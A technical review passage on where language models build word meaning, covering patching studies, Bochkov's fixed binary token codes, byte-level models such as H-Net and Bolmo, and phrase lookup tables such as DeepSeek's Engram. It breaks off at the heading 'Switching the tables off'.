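Researchers intervened on names before they intervened on split words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the token vectors of the name, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one internal vector at a time to its value from a run without noise. Restoring a feed-forward output at the last token of the name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for an attention output there. This drew attention to the last token of a name as the place where the model assembles information about the thing named.

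In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) compared the vectors at the last token of a subject's name with the stored token vectors. They decoded the 50 best-matching tokens from each vector and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share of matching tokens that appeared in those passages approached 50 percent at the last token of the name.

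The stored vectors did much worse. GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Averaging the stored vectors of a name's pieces gave 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, and the best single piece gave only 19.3 and 28.6 percent. Decoding with the output table favours late hidden states over stored vectors, so the true difference may be smaller. When the researchers set the outputs of different layers to zero, they found that the early feed-forward layers were the main source of the added information.

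These names are naturally split into several tokens, so they include cases that canonicity can't measure. But the experiments test the model's recall of facts about a subject, which involves much more than recognising its name, so they can't separate the step that identifies "Pietro Mennea" from the steps that add facts about him.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted entire layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy at most positions in the network, but deleting the first layer made accuracy collapse. They propose that models work in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, the next layers build up features of their meaning, later layers turn these into predictions, and the last layers remove what is no longer useful. As evidence for the first stage,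 they found that attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.

Later patching results support the idea that word fragments are joined in early layers, but suggest a different reason why the first layer matters. In Llama2-7B, patching any component of Layer 0 transferred no information about a word's first piece to its last piece. But removing Layer 0's feed-forward output damaged canonicity about as much as removing Layer 1's. The first layer seems to prepare each token separately before the pieces are joined. Lad and colleagues similarly describe this layer as an extension of the input table.

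## Training models whose input vectors carry no meaning

Testing whether a model needs meaningful token vectors requires training one without them. Bochkov did this in 2025 with vectors made from pictures of text, and in 2026 with vectors that encode only the token's ID number. The vectors stayed fixed throughout training, so anything the models learned about words had to go into their other weights.

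### Pictures of text

Bochkov made the 2025 vectors by drawing each token as a small black-and-white image in a standard font, placing the characters side by side for tokens such as "ing". A program then resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and converted the pixels to a list of 1,024 numbers. Bochkov used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists vary most, and re-expressed each list in terms of those directions. This step discards nothing because the models also use vectors of 1,024 numbers. Finally, Bochkov scaled each vector to length 1.

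Such vectors are still somewhat related to meaning, because words like "walk" and "walks" share letters as well as a meaning. But squeezing words of different lengths into the same square moves their letters out of line, so the vectors are less alike than the shared spelling suggests.

The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Their training error fell almost exactly as it did in otherwise identical models with a learned table. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, one model with fixed vectors scored 22.29 percent and its counterpart with a learned table scored 11.37 percent. Bochkov presents this as a large advantage in reasoning and attributes it to "representational interference", meaning that a learned table has to represent both the form and the meaning of tokens, and these goals conflict.

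MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Both models scored below that, and the one with the learned table scored less than half of it. A score that far below chance usually means that the model often gave no valid answer, or that the scoring method missed its answers. Bochkov doesn't describe how the scoring worked.

Other models in the same experiment also count against the explanation. On the astronomy questions, models with fixed vectors and Bochkov's own tokenizers scored between 20.3 and 27.3 percent. Two models with fixed vectors and the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo scored 8.0 and 5.1 percent, lower than any model with a learned table. Something other than the fixed vectors must have caused these scores. In the two later papers, which compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options, every model scored about 24 to 26 percent on MMLU, which leaves no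 advantage for interference to explain.

As a control, Bochkov trained a small model whose fixed vectors came from images of random pixels. It still learned, but took 5 to 10 times as long. Input vectors therefore don't even have to encode a token's spelling. Spelling may speed up learning because tokens with similar letters get similar vectors, so what the model learns about one can carry over to the others.

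### Sixteen bits per token

Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, removed the pictures too. The vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which is $2^{16}$, so sixteen binary digits are just enough to give each token a different code. Digit $j$ of the code for token $t$ is

$$c(t)_j=\left\lfloor\frac{t}{2^{j}}\right\rfloor \bmod 2,\qquad j=0,\dots,15$$

This is the ordinary binary form of the ID, with the smallest digit first. Take token 1,234. It equals 2 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 1,024, or $2^1+2^4+2^6+2^7+2^{10}$, so digits 1, 4, 6, 7 and 10 are ones and the rest are zeros:

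0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0

The model needs vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the token's vector repeats this code 64 times. Token 1,235 has the same code except for the first digit, so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.91 whatever the tokens mean. The codes for tokens 2,048 and 1,234 have no 1 in the same position, so the similarity of their vectors is 0.

Token IDs can carry information about the text. Bochkov describes the tokenizer's numbering as compatible with Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters. In Unicode, "A" is 65 and "a" is 97. Written in binary, these numbers differ in one digit, and the same digit separates the upper and lower case of every other plain Latin letter. If the tokenizer keeps those numbers, the model's input codes contain information about case. Bochkov also trained a version that scrambles the digits with a fixed reversible rule,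 but the pattern survives because the rule turns a constant difference into another constant difference. Shuffling the IDs at random would remove such patterns.

The experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. Over three training runs each, the models with plain codes averaged 2.36 and the models with a learned table averaged 2.44. The models with scrambled codes averaged 2.39 with slightly less training. Runs of the same design differed by nearly 5 percent, more than the 3 percent difference between plain codes and the learned table, so Bochkov claims neither that the codes are better nor that they are equivalent. The models with codes had 67 million fewer trained parameters, a reduction of about an eighth of the total.

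The learned-table models may not have been close to their best performance. In smaller supplementary tests, a 16-layer model with a learned table reached a perplexity of 2.42, so doubling the depth to 32 layers brought no improvement. These tests weren't a controlled comparison of depths, but they suggest that the training was too short or poorly tuned for the larger models.

### A larger comparison favours the learned table

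In October 2026, Bochkov repeated the comparison with models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, about six times as many as before. Four versions used fixed codes: plain, scrambled, plain with one extra layer, and rescaled so that the vectors had the same length as the rows of a learned table at the start of training.

The table shows accuracy in percent. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage without options to choose from. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

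| Test | Guessing | Learned table | Plain codes | Scrambled codes | Additional layer | Rescaled codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |
| PIQA | 50 | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 66.04 | 61.53 | 60.73 | 63.47 | 64.39 |
| MMLU | 25 | 25.32 | 25.88 | 26.11 | 25.13 | 24.74 |

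The learned table scores highest on all of these tests except MMLU, where every model scores close to chance. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, plain codes and the learned table scored nearly the same, at 38.0 and 37.8 percent. Rescaled codes, the best fixed version, keep most of the learned model's margin over chance: 86 percent on HellaSwag, 93 percent on LAMBADA and 95 percent on PIQA.

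More training didn't close the gap. After 48 billion tokens, the model with the learned table scored 54.24 percent on HellaSwag, higher than any fixed version scored after 100 billion. On LAMBADA, its lead over the version with rescaled codes grew from 1.5 points at 48 billion tokens to 3.2 points at 100 billion.

Part of the plain codes' disadvantage seems to come from the length of the vectors rather than their lack of meaning. A plain code with eight ones becomes a vector of length 32, compared with about 0.9 after rescaling. The token vector stays in the residual stream, so the layers have to add very large outputs to change the sum much. Rescaling raised LAMBADA accuracy by about 1.8 points at both checkpoints. Adding a layer restored two thirds of the removed parameters but hardly changed the LAMBADA score, so a shortage of parameters probably isn't the main problem.

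Each design was trained only once. The gap on HellaSwag is more than twice the spread among the four fixed versions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all four comparisons use the same model with a learned table, so one unusually good run of that model could produce the gap in all four.

The difference from the earlier results could have several causes, since the models, the training text and the tokenizer all changed. The tokenizer gets too little attention. Bochkov's 2025 tokenizers average about two characters of English per token, compared with about four for GPT-4's. If the smaller 2026 models used one of these, few English words had their own token, so a learned table could store few word meanings. The October models use an ordinary tokenizer, in which many common words have their own token.

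Bochkov concludes that a learned table is useful but not necessary. A table gives the model one place to store what it learns about each token, and training can adjust one row without changing the others. With fixed codes, any change in how a layer responds to one binary digit affects every token that has a one there, which is about half of a full vocabulary. This is a plausible reason for the lower scores. The claim that a table is not necessary covers only abilities that these models have. All five score near chance on MMLU, so their results don't show whether the knowledge it tests would be harder to learn without a table.

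### The output table still learns

All of these models still learn token vectors, because each keeps a trainable output table with one vector per token. In the October models, this table has 100.7 million parameters, the same number as the learned input table that the codes replace.

The model uses the output row for " horse" only to compute how probable " horse" is as the next token, not when " horse" appears in the input. The row can still shape what the layers learn, because training pushes the hidden state before " horse" towards it. So groups of related words, like those in RoBERTa's shared table, could form in the output table even if the input table is fixed. The layers then learn to map meaningless codes into a space that the output table helps to organise. Bochkov acknowledges that the experiment doesn't demonstrate a language model without learned vocabulary parameters.

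An older experiment suggests that the output table matters more than the input table. In *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation*, Welch, Mihalcea and Kummerfeld (2020) trained an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers that processes text one word at a time. They tried every valid combination of random or pretrained vectors, fixed or trainable, at the input and the output. The model became moderately worse when random vectors were fixed at the input and far worse when they were fixed at the output.

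Welch and colleagues also got some of their best results with meaningful input vectors, which they trained beforehand on a larger collection of similar text and then kept fixed. The benefit came mostly from rare words and shrank when they replaced those words with a placeholder. For a word that a model sees only a few times, a good stored vector can supply information that the layers have had little chance to learn. These results used a vocabulary of whole words, and the advantage disappeared when they switched to word pieces.

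A next step would be to keep the output table fixed as well, or to have the model predict the sixteen digits of the next token's code. If the model still performed well, that would be strong evidence that the layers don't need any learned token vectors. Poor performance would be harder to interpret, since a model could represent the input text well and still struggle to express its predictions through arbitrary codes.

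### Word vectors computed from a single token

Bochkov's 2025 paper attributes meaning to the way attention and feed-forward layers combine tokens. A second objection is that the first layers could compute a word vector from each token's code alone, and so serve the same purpose as a table of learned word vectors.

In "one-hot" input, each token's vector has a single one and otherwise zeros. Multiplying a matrix by such a vector picks out one column, so every token in effect has its own learned vector in that matrix. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), which studies simple feed-forward networks, observes that with such input the first weight matrix functions as a learned embedding.

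Sixteen-digit codes don't allow quite as direct a substitution. If a matrix $W$ acts on the input vector $x(t)$, the result is

$$W x(t)=\sum_{j=0}^{15} c(t)_j\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is a learned vector for digit $j$, shared by all tokens that have a one there. A token's vector can only be a sum of these sixteen, so the matrix alone can't put " horse" near " pony" without also moving thousands of unrelated tokens.

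The feed-forward layer removes this limit because it isn't linear. Suppose a neuron has a weight of +1 for each of the five digits that are ones in token 1,234, and −1 for each of the others. Token 1,234 then activates it more strongly than any other token does. The layer can attach a vector to that neuron and add it to the residual stream whenever token 1,234 occurs, much as in the key-value account of feed-forward layers. Each layer of the October models has 8,192 neurons for 49,152 tokens, so one layer can't reserve a neuron for every token. It could reserve neurons for the most frequent tokens, or several neurons and layers could jointly supply the tokens' vectors.

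Ordinary models give some reason to expect this. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the input table, and deleting that layer ruins a model's predictions. There is even more reason to expect a model with meaningless input vectors to use its early layers this way. But Bochkov didn't measure anything inside the layers, and says that the results don't locate semantic information in any particular layer.

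Several experiments could settle this. The easiest would use the models Bochkov has released. Researchers could run each token through a model by itself and check after every layer whether words with related meanings have similar hidden states. If " horse" is close to " pony" after two layers, those layers have built word vectors without context.

Researchers could test causally whether the first few layers act as a lookup table, giving each token the same vector whatever its context. At each position in a normal text, they would replace the hidden state after those layers with the one the model computes for that token alone. If the model's predictions hardly change, the layers are acting as a table. Researchers could also train models with no attention in the first few layers, so that those layers process each token separately, and compare them with models that have attention but no feed-forward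 layers there.

Another useful test would compare fixed codes and learned tables separately on words with their own token and words the tokenizer splits. In both models, the layers have to combine the fragments of split words. If the learned table's advantage comes mostly from whole-word tokens, the table is probably storing word meanings that early layers would otherwise have to compute.

Bochkov proposes a different control that replaces the binary digits with random numbers but keeps the same sixteen positions and vector length. This would show whether binary codes have any special advantage, but not where meaning forms. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reverses the design by training the input and output tables and freezing the layers between them at their random starting values. Using that design with the text and tests from Bochkov's experiments would show how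 well a model can perform when only the tables are trained.

### Models that read bytes

Models that read text as bytes or characters avoid both objections. There are only 256 possible bytes, so neither the input nor the output table can store a vector for each word. Processing each byte separately can't produce word meaning either, because the letter "h" gives almost no information about whether the word is "horse" or "house". Bochkov points out that such models still train their input vectors, but a vector for "h" can hold little more than facts about the letter. If such a model handles words well, its layers must combine information from several positions.

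CANINE and ByT5, both from 2022, were early transformers of this type. CANINE reads Unicode characters and ByT5 reads bytes. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), ByT5's developers found that byte-level models cope better with noise and spelling variation. The drawback is that the inputs are longer. An English sentence of 200 tokens becomes about 1,000 bytes, and the layers have to process every one.

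Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, reduce this cost with a design called H-Net. A small encoder reads the bytes, a rule learned in training divides them into chunks, and a large main network processes one vector per chunk. A small decoder then turns the results back into predictions of single bytes. The rule compares the encoder's vectors at neighbouring bytes:

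$$p_t=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\cos\big(W_q\hat x_t,\;W_k\hat x_{t-1}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the encoder's vector at byte $t$, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. A new chunk starts where $p_t$ is at least 0.5, meaning the two transformed vectors are dissimilar. The main network receives only the vectors from these positions. In the two-level version, a second rule groups the chunks again.

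Hwang and colleagues trained H-Net and an ordinary token-based transformer on the same text with the same amount of computation. At the larger of two sizes, the token model averaged 55.5 percent on seven tests, H-Net with one level averaged 56.2, and H-Net with two levels averaged 58.2. A model can therefore learn about words as well or better without a table of word vectors, at least up to about 1.6 billion parameters.

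They also tested the models on altered HellaSwag questions, although all of them had trained only on clean text.

| HellaSwag text | Token model | H-Net, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random casing | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Characters dropped | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Characters repeated | 28.5% | 33.0% |

With random casing, as in "I can wRiTe", the token model does barely better than guessing, while H-Net keeps about half of its margin over guessing. Text in all capitals barely reduces H-Net's margin but nearly halves the token model's. Much larger token models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, lose little or nothing on text in capitals, so they probably learn this robustness from a lot of text. H-Net gets part of it with less training because its input shows which letters a word contains. Dropped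 and repeated characters still hurt both H-Net and the smaller token model badly, so access to the letters isn't enough to recover a misspelled word.

An ordinary transformer that reads bytes, without chunks, did much worse in the same study. At the smaller size it averaged 44.1 percent, compared with 53.3 for the token model. Both models used the same amount of computation, and because byte sequences are much longer, the byte model could have only 210 million parameters, compared with the token model's 760 million. Its low score therefore doesn't show that a plain transformer can't form words from bytes.

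In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate the two factors in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models with the same training computation. On a test of letter manipulation, their 1-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.6 percent and the token model scored 76.4 percent. These byte models aren't a pure case of input vectors without meaning, because their input adds stored vectors for short sequences of bytes, which could hold information about particular words.

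### Where word-like units form

H-Net's developers didn't specify where words begin or end, but the one-level version starts most of its chunks at spaces. Its chunks average 4.7 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokenizer. In the two-level version, the second level produces words and short groups of words, like "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a text, H-Net still often divided it between words, so it doesn't rely only on the space character.

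*SOMBRERO* (2026), which studies how such models place their boundaries, explains that when a chunk starts at a space, the model still predicts that space from the previous chunk. The new chunk gives the model more computation for predicting the first letter of the next word. The boundaries could therefore mark the places where the next byte is hard to guess, which in English are mostly the ends of words. Whatever the boundaries mark, the encoder has read the whole word by the time it reaches the space, so the vector it passes on can represent that word. This resembles detokenization in ordinary models, where the whole-word representation appears at the last fragment.

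H-Net's design forces it to form chunks. Wang and colleagues looked for similar units in a byte model that has no chunking step. They had it copy strings of English words written without spaces, and recorded which earlier positions it attended to. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model kept attending to the same position while writing several letters in a row. The model seems to collect information about a word at one position and read it from there.

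Wang and colleagues tested whether these collected vectors are sufficient, which attention patterns alone can't show. Without retraining the model, they averaged the hidden states within spans of about four bytes, ran a block of layers on only the averages, and then restored the full sequence. The model's scores stayed close to normal when 7 of its 28 layers were restricted this way, but the same treatment severely damaged a token model's performance.

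The comparison with the token model isn't quite fair, because a token already covers about four bytes, so merging four tokens would average over several words instead of parts of one. A separate small model chose the spans, using a method from the Byte Latent Transformer, another model that groups bytes. The spans don't necessarily match the positions that attracted attention in the copying task. The byte model tolerated averaging only from about the 17th layer onwards, whereas Busigin and Pinter locate most of the joining of fragments in the first 6 to 30 percent of a token model's layers. The byte model may form words later, or it may form them early and keep using the separate letters for a while. The intervention does show that its late layers can work with units about the size of a short word.

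Stored and computed word vectors can also replace each other. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an existing token model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte model. They kept its main transformer and trained a small network to supply the vectors that the input table had provided. The resulting model, Bolmo, scored 65.5 percent on multiple-choice science and technology questions, compared with 66.3 for the original Olmo 3. The gap was larger in mathematics, where Bolmo scored 48.9 and Olmo 3 scored 55.3. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training in general rather than the conversion to bytes.

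Bolmo still uses the old table of token vectors. For each byte, it finds the longest token that ends there and adds that token's stored vector to the byte's own. Minixhofer and colleagues report that this isn't strictly necessary, because a larger encoder generally performs as well, but looking up a vector takes less computation than constructing it.

They also compared training the new network to imitate the stored token vectors directly with training it to produce vectors that led to the same hidden states after the main transformer's first four layers. The second method worked substantially better. Copying the table exactly apparently matters less than giving the early layers vectors from which they can compute the same result.

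## Adding lookup tables for tokens and phrases

Fixed ID codes remove stored information about words from a model's input. Other researchers have done the opposite by giving models many more stored vectors, including vectors for phrases. If an ordinary model uses several layers to work out what a phrase refers to, a model that can look the phrase up should need less computation.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* for Engram, a lookup table developed at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Their example is "Diana, Princess of Wales". When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the hidden state at "Wales" in an ordinary model, the first two layers gave a country, the fourth gave a royal title, and only the sixth gave Diana herself. In Cheng and colleagues' view, the model uses a lot of computation to reconstruct something it could have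 stored.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Take "Alexander the Great", and suppose that each word is one token. At the position of " Great", Engram does the following:

1. It replaces each token ID with an ID shared by all tokens that differ only in casing, spacing or accents, so "Great" and " great" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. It takes the last two shared IDs ("the great") and the last three ("alexander the great").
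3. It applies eight hash functions to each sequence. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns the sequence into a row number.
4. It fetches one row from each of sixteen tables and joins the rows into a single vector $e_i$, which has 1,280 numbers in the main experiments.
5. It compares this vector with the hidden state to decide how strongly to add it.

Hashing is necessary because a table with a row for every possible sequence of three IDs would need almost a quadrillion rows. Hashing makes different phrases share rows, but two unrelated phrases will rarely share a row in all eight tables.

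The last step uses a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

$$k_i=W_K e_i,\qquad v_i=W_V e_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_i)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(k_i)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $h_i$ is the hidden state, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engram adds $\alpha_i v_i$ to the residual stream, along with a small correction computed from nearby positions. The layer's attention and feed-forward parts then run as usual.

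The normalisation gives both vectors a length of about $\sqrt d$, so apart from learned scaling factors the gate is

$$\alpha_i=\sigma\big(\sqrt d\,\cos(h_i,k_i)\big)$$

In the main experiments $d$ is 2,560, so $\sqrt d$ is about 51, and a slight match or mismatch with the hidden state is enough to open or close the gate. A cosine similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and a similarity of −0.05 gives 0.07.

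The fetched vector is the same whenever these tokens occur in this order. The gate can strengthen or weaken it but can't change its direction. If a phrase has two senses, later layers still have to select between them.

Cheng and colleagues show gates that open widely at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". Their model computes eight gates at each position, because it has two Engram modules and splits the residual stream into four branches. They chose the gates that best matched recognisable phrases, so the pictures don't show how a typical gate behaves.

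### Tables compared with extra experts

Larger models usually perform better, so a fair test of the table has to keep the model's size constant. Cheng and colleagues did this with mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The other experts add parameters without adding computation for that token. The same is true of table rows that the model doesn't fetch, so researchers can replace experts with rows.

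The baseline had 72 of these experts per layer. The Engram model had 55 and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion numbers. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
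| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about mostly obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the results table gives 3.0. The higher figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.

Reasoning scores improved by five points, while PopQA scores hardly changed. This would be surprising if the table simply gave the model more room for facts. The large gain on poetry is easier to explain, since well-known lines are fixed sequences of tokens.

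The table also helped with long texts. Cheng and colleagues continued training both models on long documents, then hid several facts in a text and asked for all of them. The baseline found 84.2 percent of them and the Engram model found 97.0 percent. The Engram score was the same when they started from an earlier checkpoint that predicted text only as well as the baseline, so better general prediction doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that lookups free attention from handling nearby words, which is plausible, but they infer this from the scores and didn't measure what attention did.

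### How large the table should be

To find the best division between experts and tables, Cheng and colleagues varied a share $\rho$:

$$P_{\text{table}}=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{spare}}$$

$P_{\text{spare}}$ is the number of parameters that a given token doesn't use. With $\rho=1$, all of them belong to experts. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the prediction error (loss) fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 when the table received about 20 percent of the spare parameters. The best share was 20 to 25 percent at both training budgets tested. With about 60 percent in the table, the models did no better than with experts alone, and with larger tables they did worse.

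The U-shaped curve is weaker evidence than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They take it as confirmation that lookup and computation do different jobs, but it would also appear if the two did overlapping jobs with diminishing returns, because the first rows added would be the most useful and the first experts removed the least useful. The poor results with very large tables are more informative because they show that stored phrases can't replace most of the model's computation.

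Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with a simpler design that has no gate. They work on LongCat, a family of models from the Chinese company Meituan. The model averages each token vector with vectors for the sequences ending at that token, and passes the result to the first layer. Adding tables worked better than adding experts only when a model already had many experts, and the tables lost this advantage when they took up more than about half of all parameters.

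Liu and colleagues then trained two models with 68.5 billion parameters each. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 31.4 billion of its parameters in tables, and the other model has experts in place of the tables. After 1.3 trillion training tokens, LongCat-Flash-Lite scored higher on BBH (43.7 vs. 38.5) and the reading test DROP (52.4 vs. 47.9), but slightly lower on MMLU (64.0 vs. 64.8). The reasoning gain is therefore more consistent between the two studies than the gain in broad knowledge.

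Lower loss doesn't always produce better answers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen team, 2026) found that larger tables kept lowering the loss while benchmark accuracy levelled off. When the number of parameters was fixed, the division that gave the lowest loss did not give the highest accuracy. Cheng and colleagues based their recommended 20 to 25 percent on loss alone.

### Whether lookups save layers

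Cheng and colleagues say that Engram in effect makes a model deeper, because early layers no longer have to reconstruct fixed phrases. To test this, they applied the logit lens to each layer and measured how far its prediction was from the model's final prediction. The Engram models got closer to their final predictions in fewer layers than models without Engram, and the difference was largest in the early layers.

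This doesn't show that the table supplies the meaning of phrases, because a table that stored only how often each word follows a short sequence would also bring early predictions closer to the final ones. Programs used such counts to predict text long before transformers. They could predict "Wales" after "Princess of" without any information about the princess.

Their comparison of hidden states is better evidence. They ran the baseline and the Engram model on the same texts and collected hidden states at the last token of each name. In every layer, they computed how similar each name's vector was to every other name's. They then used centered kernel alignment, which measures how well two such patterns of similarity agree, to match the layers of one model with those of the other. The matching depth for Engram layer $j$ is

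$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}\,i}{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{ij}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the agreement between baseline layer $i$ and Engram layer $j$, and $I_j$ contains the five baseline layers that agree most with layer $j$. Layer 5 of the Engram model matched the baseline at a depth of about 12.

The formula makes the first layers look deeper than they are. Even if Engram's layer 1 agreed best with the baseline's first five layers, its matching depth would be about 3. But this can't explain the result for layer 5, because the five layers centred on it have an average depth of 5. The Engram model seems to distinguish names in early layers in a way that the baseline does only in later ones.

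The measurement covers only the ends of names, where a phrase table should help most. It also doesn't show what the later layers do with the freed computation. The better reasoning scores are consistent with that computation going to harder problems, but the scores could have other causes.

Cheng and colleagues also tested where in the model the table works best. They added 1.6 billion table parameters to a 12-layer model whose loss was 1.808. A single table before the second layer's attention lowered the loss to 1.770. The table helped less before the first layer's attention, and its benefit also shrank as they moved it deeper than the second layer. Their explanation is that the gate needs one round of attention to take account of context, and that after this, an earlier lookup saves more work. Two smaller tables, at layers 2 and 6, lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

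An early table might also work better because more layers remain to use what it supplies, even if it doesn't replace any computation in the early layers. The Qwen team also found no consistently best depth in their own placement test. The results for early placement are therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary model does in its first layers.

If lookups mainly save depth, models with many layers should benefit less. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they added layers while keeping half of the parameters in tables. The tables' advantage over experts shrank markedly beyond 20 of their layers, which correspond to about 40 ordinary layers. Wider models benefited more.

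Liu and colleagues explain the pattern differently. Their tables add information only at the input, and that information's share of the residual stream shrinks as more layers add their outputs. In an early experiment, the first attention output was about ten times as large as the vector it was added to. Enlarging the input vectors lowered the loss by 0.02, which supports their explanation. The results with deeper models fit both explanations.

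A more direct test would measure how the layers join word fragments in models with and without a table. Patching experiments on ordinary models indicate that much of this joining happens in the first few layers. If a table takes over the joining, disabling an early feed-forward output should damage the representation of a split word less in an Engram model than in the baseline.

*NGM* (2026) builds phrase vectors from a trained model's existing token vectors, without further training. This gives the model a combination of the tokens early but adds no stored information about the phrase. Comparing this method with a learned table of phrases would help show how much of the table's benefit comes from stored knowledge.

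### Tables for single tokens and bytes

A lookup table can also hold additional vectors for single tokens. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes single-token and phrase tables as versions of the same design, differing only in the length of the sequence that selects a row. But the two kinds of table test different sources of word meaning. A single-token table can store a meaning for " signature", but it can't have a row for the same word split into "sign" + "ature".

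Google's Gemma 3n and a research design called STEM use single-token tables with separate vectors for each layer. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which a stored vector replaces part of the feed-forward computation:

$$\mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}(x_i)=W_d^{(\ell)}\Big(\mathrm{SiLU}\big(W_g^{(\ell)}x_i\big)\odot E^{(\ell)}[t_i]\Big)$$

$W_d^{(\ell)}$ and $W_g^{(\ell)}$ are learned matrices, SiLU is a non-linear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The model looks up the vector on the right in layer $\ell$'s own table, whereas an ordinary layer of this type would compute it from $x_i$ using another matrix.

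Context has more influence here than in Engram. The hidden state $x_i$ produces a separate multiplier for each number in the stored vector, so it can strengthen some parts and suppress others, such as those for one sense of "bank".

Even so, these tables did worse than an input table for token sequences with the same total number of parameters. Liu and colleagues then gave each layer its own table for sequences, which did slightly better than a single input table in a first test but showed no consistent advantage in wider or deeper models.

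*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trained a small model with Engram, froze the finished table, and used it to train a second model. The second model benefited when it could look up sequences of up to seven tokens. In a version limited to single tokens, switching the table on or off made little difference, perhaps because an ordinary model already has a vector for each token.

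Models that read bytes have more to gain from tables for sequences. The Byte Latent Transformer adds hashed vectors for sequences of three to eight bytes to each byte's vector. Versions with these tables predicted text considerably better than versions without them, and the tables for shorter sequences helped more than those for longer ones. A sequence of eight bytes can cover a whole word, so the model's input can contain stored information about particular words even though its vocabulary consists of bytes.

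Stanford researchers introduced Backpack models in 2023. These models give each token a fixed set of sense vectors, 16 in the main version. A transformer reads the context, but it only sets the weights for summing the sense vectors of the words in the text, and this sum determines the prediction. The design explicitly separates stored meaning from context, and researchers can change a model's behaviour by editing one sense. Because the designers imposed this separation, a Backpack model's success doesn't show that ordinary transformers separate the two in the same way.

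### Lookup tables in released models

Developers have put phrase tables into large models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes Engram as part of the model of the same name, and the reports on LongCat and Qwen describe similar tables.

| Model | Parameters in tables | Other parameters | Location of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | Layers 2 and 15 |
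| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | Layer 2 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | Input |

DeepSeek extended the lookups to sequences of four tokens. It dropped the correction from nearby positions because the improvement didn't justify the added complexity.

Lookup tables are appealing partly because they can be stored in cheaper memory. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows before the layer needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters outside the graphics processor's memory and lost at most 2.8 percent of the model's speed. DeepSeek chose the two layers to balance memory use during training. A developer could adopt such tables for these reasons without taking any view on how other models represent words.

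### Switching the tables off

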